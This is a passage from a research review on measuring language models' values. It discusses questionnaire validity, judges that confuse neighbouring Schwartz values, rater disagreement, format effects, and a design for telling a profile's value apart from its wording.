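The two questionnaires ranked a model's values in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the longer questionnaire and the generation scores was only 0.31. The value that an item measures explained 53% of the variation in answers to the longer questionnaire, compared with 23% expected by chance. It explained no more of the variation in the generation scores than expected by chance.

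One likely reason is that models can tell what a questionnaire item is about. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given value, the average F1 score was 0.69 for the 40-item questionnaire and 0.09 for the realistic replies, which the researchers tested on values and personality traits together. Rewriting the questionnaire to hide the clues reduced the variation explained by values from 53% to 43%, but the drop appeared in only five of the eight models and could be due to chance. A similar rewrite of a personality questionnaire reduced the explained variation more clearly, from 49% to 24%.

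The generation scores are also flawed, because the probability of a reply depends on its length and phrasing as well as its values. The gap between the methods persisted when the researchers adjusted for length. But the replies are a weak measure even for people, since the linked values explained only 8% of the variation when human raters judged them, compared with 2% by chance. The lack of a pattern in the models is therefore weak evidence that values don't influence what the models write.

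In the part of the study closest to value inference, seven of the models received demographic personas, such as "male" or "right-wing", which name no values. The table gives the cosine similarity between the resulting shifts in the models' values and the differences between groups in the European Social Survey. A negative number means the model's values shifted in the opposite direction to the human group's.

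| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Generation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Average of all eight personas | 0.60 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaire, the models seemed to infer values from demographics. In the generation scores, the similarities for opposite personas had opposite signs. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so we would expect this if both personas shifted the model in roughly the same direction. Such a shift would be a general side effect of playing a person, like the rise in security that Han and colleagues found in GPT-4o under every persona.

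Researchers can check for this problem by measuring how the same profile affects both questionnaire answers and written advice, and counting only the effect on the advice as evidence about advice. Comparing opposite profiles, as in the basic test design, would also remove any shift that both profiles produce.

### Values that don't reach the answer

Even a sound questionnaire might not predict a model's decisions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared questionnaire answers with choices in 3,000 situations described on Reddit. For each situation, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one possible action per Schwartz value. There are ten values, so this produced 20 actions, which the researchers arranged into five questions with four options each. Ten models and 47 people then chose the actions they preferred, though each person saw only a sample of about 110 questions.

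The values people and models expressed in questionnaires correlated weakly with those behind their choices, at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. With only ten values to compare, the difference between the two figures means little. The low human correlation matters more because it affects the standard for judging models. Questionnaire data can predict how someone who values independence would rate security, but that person might weigh security differently when choosing between real options. The human standard should therefore come from people doing the same task as the model, such as choosing between pieces of career advice.

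The options themselves also influenced the results. Every pair of models made nearly identical choices overall, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, and the average human choices correlated with the models' at 0.99. Some actions were probably better advice than others, whatever the chooser's values. A model's raw choices are therefore weak evidence of its priorities, and researchers need to compare its choices with and without a profile on the same options.

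#### Inference that counts as an error

Huang and colleagues also tested four models under two instructions. The first told the model to select the action that best reflected a given value, and the second told it to act as a person who strongly holds that value. The models averaged 88.7% accuracy under the first instruction and did worse under the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for the value of achievement. The researchers describe this as resistance to role-play.

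Some of these errors could be value inference. Suppose the founder's question has four options, representing self-direction, stimulation, security and benevolence. A model playing someone who prizes self-direction might choose the stimulation option because such people also tend to like novelty. The scoring would count this as a failure, since it accepts only the self-direction option.

The existing answers could help settle this. A model that picks the stimulation option when told to select has confused two values. If it picks that option more often when told to play a person, the increase might come from inference. If it picks security more often instead, resistance to the role or a cautious default would explain this better.

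#### Values lost between reasoning and reply

Free text adds another step at which a value can disappear. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) assembled 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice. A model first stated, for each of the ten values, whether its advice should encourage the value, discourage it or stay neutral. It then wrote the advice under two conditions, both immediately ("fast") and after four steps of written reasoning ("slow"). A judge built from two GPT-4.1 models labelled the values in the text.

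The researchers compared the stated and expressed values using an F1 score averaged over the three labels. On 500 scenarios, the four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 in the fast condition, while random labels scored about 0.30. Reasoning lowered the score by around 0.04 for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash.

These scores probably overstate the gap. The judge agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so some mismatches will be judging errors. The scoring also treats a value the advice never mentions as neutral. If a model's output lists self-direction, security and benevolence as values to encourage, a short reply that leaves one out counts as a mismatch, even if the reply suits the question.

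The reasoning condition shows how a score could miss a value that the model inferred. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over into the advice. It might therefore reason that the founder would enjoy a challenge, then give advice about savings. A judge who saw only the advice would conclude that the model had inferred nothing about stimulation.

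To find out whether the model failed to infer a value or failed to use it, researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation to estimate the user's unnamed values. If the estimate were accurate but the advice remained unchanged, that would mean the model can infer the value but doesn't use it. The conversation has to be separate because the request itself could prompt an inference the model would not otherwise make.

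### Judges that confuse neighbouring values

A judge's mistakes can also look like inference. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested how well models identify the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each Schwartz value. They first had two models label a large pool of texts and kept only those where both models agreed. Two people then labelled each text independently, and at least one agreed with the models' label for 95% of the texts.

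Across the 20 models that gave usable answers, the model's first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among its top three 89.2% of the time. Ambiguous texts explain little of the error, because accuracy rose only to 70.6% on texts where both people had confirmed the label.

In about half of the errors (50.9%), the models confused adjacent values. If the errors had been random, but with the same number on each value and the same labels overused, the figure would have been 24.4%. For several pairs of values, the models mostly mistook one value for the other and less often the reverse.

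| Value in the text | Value the models chose | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

These errors matter because the neighbouring values that a judge confuses are also the ones a model would infer from each other. Suppose that a judge mistakes one in five sentences about self-direction for stimulation. Without a profile, the advice to the founder has five sentences about self-direction, one about stimulation and four about security. When the profile names self-direction, the model adds five more sentences about self-direction and changes nothing else. The judge would then count one more sentence about stimulation, even though the model added none.

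| Value | No profile: actual sentences | No profile: judge's count | With profile: actual sentences | With profile: judge's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Stimulation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Security as a share of all sentences | 40% | 40% | 27% | 27% |

The judge finds one more sentence about stimulation and four more about self-direction, so stimulation appears to rise a quarter as much. That is almost exactly what the average human correlation of 0.26 between adjacent values would predict, though the model inferred nothing. If the judge mislabels a share e of the sentences, the apparent rise in the neighbour relative to the named value is

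e ÷ (1 − e)

A value's share of the advice can also fall when the number of sentences about it stays the same. In the last row, the advice still has four sentences about security, but their share falls from 40% to 27% because the extra sentences about independence make the text longer. A researcher who reported only shares would see security fall, just as the value circle predicts. Centring the scores has a similar effect, since a rise in one value lowers the centred scores of all the others. Reporting uncentred scores for each value as well would address this problem, even if relative scores better describe the advice the user receives.

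Subtracting the score of the answer given without a profile removes a constant bias, such as a judge that always overstates openness to change. Chetvergov and colleagues found that the models' labels overstated that group of values by 4.9 percentage points. The subtraction doesn't remove confusion between neighbouring values, because that confusion grows as an answer expresses the named value more strongly. Kim and colleagues' evaluator, which ranks answers instead of scoring them, could have the same problem if its judge ranked talk of independence high on stimulation.

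To correct for confusion, researchers can give the judge texts that people agree express independence without excitement, and calculate how often it labels them as stimulation. In the example, the expected error is 0.25 × 4 = 1 sentence, and subtracting it leaves no shift. Each judge needs its own correction because models differ greatly in their mistakes. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the most accurate model, Gemma-4-26B, labelled 86% of all texts correctly.

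A judge's errors could be larger on career advice than in this study, because advice mixes several values and the study selected clear examples in which one dominates. They could also be smaller if the judge is given definitions of the values, since the study gave the models only the names and definitions might help them tell neighbouring values apart. Confusion between opposing values is less of a concern, as it accounted for only 6.4% of errors. A fall in security that remains in the uncentred scores would therefore be more convincing evidence of inference than an equal rise in stimulation.

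### Readers who see different values

Human readers often disagree about the values in a text, so they are not a simple solution. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 social media posts on Schwartz's 19 refined values. Participants first received training and had to pass a short test. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post.

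| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The correlation measure understates agreement because most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If two people each find one faint value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare methods. In that comparison, two people agree slightly more with each other than with the untrained GPT-4o.

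The researchers trained the fine-tuned model on average ratings from the 600 posts with the most agreement. An average is usually closer to any one person's view than another person's view is, so the model's higher score doesn't mean that it has found the true values in a post. The model agreed with individuals about as closely as the average rating of eight or more people did.

Some of the disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security, how strongly people held the value predicted how readily they saw it in a post. If researchers compared ratings of the advice from founders who love independence with ratings from cautious employees, they might mistake a difference between readers for a difference in the text.

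A better design has the same people rate the advice written with and without the profile, in random order and without knowing which is which, so that their personal tendencies largely cancel out. Disagreement between raters still adds noise, which a small study can't average away. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's 51 readers reported no change in unnamed values, but a small shift could have gone undetected. Some values are also harder to judge than others. People disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, and least about personal security, dominance and resources. A study will therefore probably need more readers to rate the founder's concern for family than to rate the founder's concern for savings.

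### One model, several value profiles

The format of a test can change a model's apparent values even when the situations stay the same. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented 5,144 situations from four existing datasets to 35 model configurations, including base and instruction-tuned models. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs, and wrote its own reply.

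The researchers derived a ranking of ten values from each format. Among the 17 configurations with enough data, the median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free replies, and 0.43 for ratings and free replies. A 40-item questionnaire had almost no relation to the free replies (0.04). The leading values changed too:

- Ratings put conformity and benevolence first.
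- Choices put self-direction and conformity first.
- Free replies put benevolence and security first.

These comparisons are exploratory, because no configuration had enough scorable text in all four datasets to meet the researchers' own standard. They still suggest that combining formats is risky. If a study measured a model's default values from its choices and its values under a profile from its written advice, security could appear to rise just because free replies emphasise it more. The study would need to use the same format for both.

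The order of the options affected the choices of all 18 configurations that met the standard for this test, so researchers should present each pair in both orders. In a separate test, all 17 qualifying configurations preferred their own earlier reply to ready-made alternatives. A multiple-choice test of inference should therefore avoid options written by the model it tests.

#### The scorer and the situation

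Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same free replies with five automatic methods. One found no value in 47% of the replies, while another found more than one value in 96% of them. Each agreed with a third method on the strongest value in only about one in three replies. The first method could miss a real shift in the founder's advice, and the second could report shifts in values that the advice barely touches.

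The five methods agreed much better on broad averages. When the researchers tested whether the values in a model's free replies resembled those in its ratings or choices for the same situation, all five agreed on the direction in at least 94% of comparisons. This suggests that the direction of an average shift is safer to report than its size or whether it appears in a single answer. A study of value inference should use at least two scorers with different methods and check each against human labels for the same kind of text.

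The type of situation also matters. In the *STONIC* data, ratings predicted choices about half as well in situations from *Value Portrait* as in those from the other three datasets. Huang and colleagues found that models' choices about relationships and ethics formed one cluster of value profiles, while those about careers, money and education formed another. Subtracting each question's baseline removes this difference, but the size of the shift could still vary by topic, so the test should cover several topics.

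### Separating a value from its wording

A model could pass all these checks by responding to a profile's wording without estimating what the user values. For example, a profile that uses words about independence could lead to adventurous advice solely through the learned association described earlier.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, developed a method that could separate these explanations. It links a value to a superficial feature and then breaks the link:

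1. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user between two kinds of AI assistant. The user always prefers, say, an assistant that is formal and promotes universalism over one that is informal and promotes justice. The choices fit a preference for universalism and a preference for formality equally well.
2. The model then predicts the user's choice between an informal assistant that promotes universalism and a formal one that promotes justice. The first option matches the value, and the second matches the style.

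The main score is the share of predictions that match the value. Across nine models, it averaged 0.30, and every model scored below the 0.50 expected by chance. More examples made almost no difference. An explicit instruction to follow the underlying value raised the average to 0.33. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the models' explanations often focused on the superficial features.

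The result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the user's earlier choices support both predictions equally, so a model that follows style has not made a logical error. The human checks don't show what people would do on the same task, because participants were told which value the user preferred, while the models had to infer it from examples. Participants predicted the matching choice 91% of the time, and the models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. The models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

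A value profile avoids the hardest part of this task because it states the named value outright. The model could still be picking up the unnamed values from the profile's wording, which the same design can test. Researchers would write profiles that combine each of two values with each of two writing styles, then measure how strongly the model's advice expresses stimulation.

| Profile | Named value | Style | Stimulation if the model infers from the value | Stimulation if the model follows the words |
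|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She decides for herself how to do her work" | Self-direction | Plain | Rises | No change |
| "She blazes her own trail" | Self-direction | Adventurous | Rises | Rises |
| "She keeps her family's customs" | Tradition | Plain | Falls | No change |
| "She charges into every feast her ancestors kept" | Tradition | Adventurous | Falls | Rises |

Both the value and the wording of a profile can affect a model's scores. The average difference between the self-direction and tradition profiles gives the effect of the value, and the average difference between the adventurous and plain profiles gives the effect of the wording.

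Wording can legitimately affect a model's answer. If the founder wrote "I blaze my own trail", that phrase would be some evidence of a taste for adventure. But when a program has turned questionnaire scores into sentences, its choice of phrase is not evidence about the user. Researchers should therefore tell the model that a program wrote the sentences, so that it has no reason to read anything into their style.

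The design still doesn't test whether the concept of independence brings up the concept of novelty regardless of how the profile is worded. Researchers could check for this by attributing the same profile to someone whose values shouldn't affect the advice, such as the founder's landlord. If the stimulation score rises as much when the landlord loves independence as when the founder does, the model is associating ideas rather than inferring the values of the person asking.
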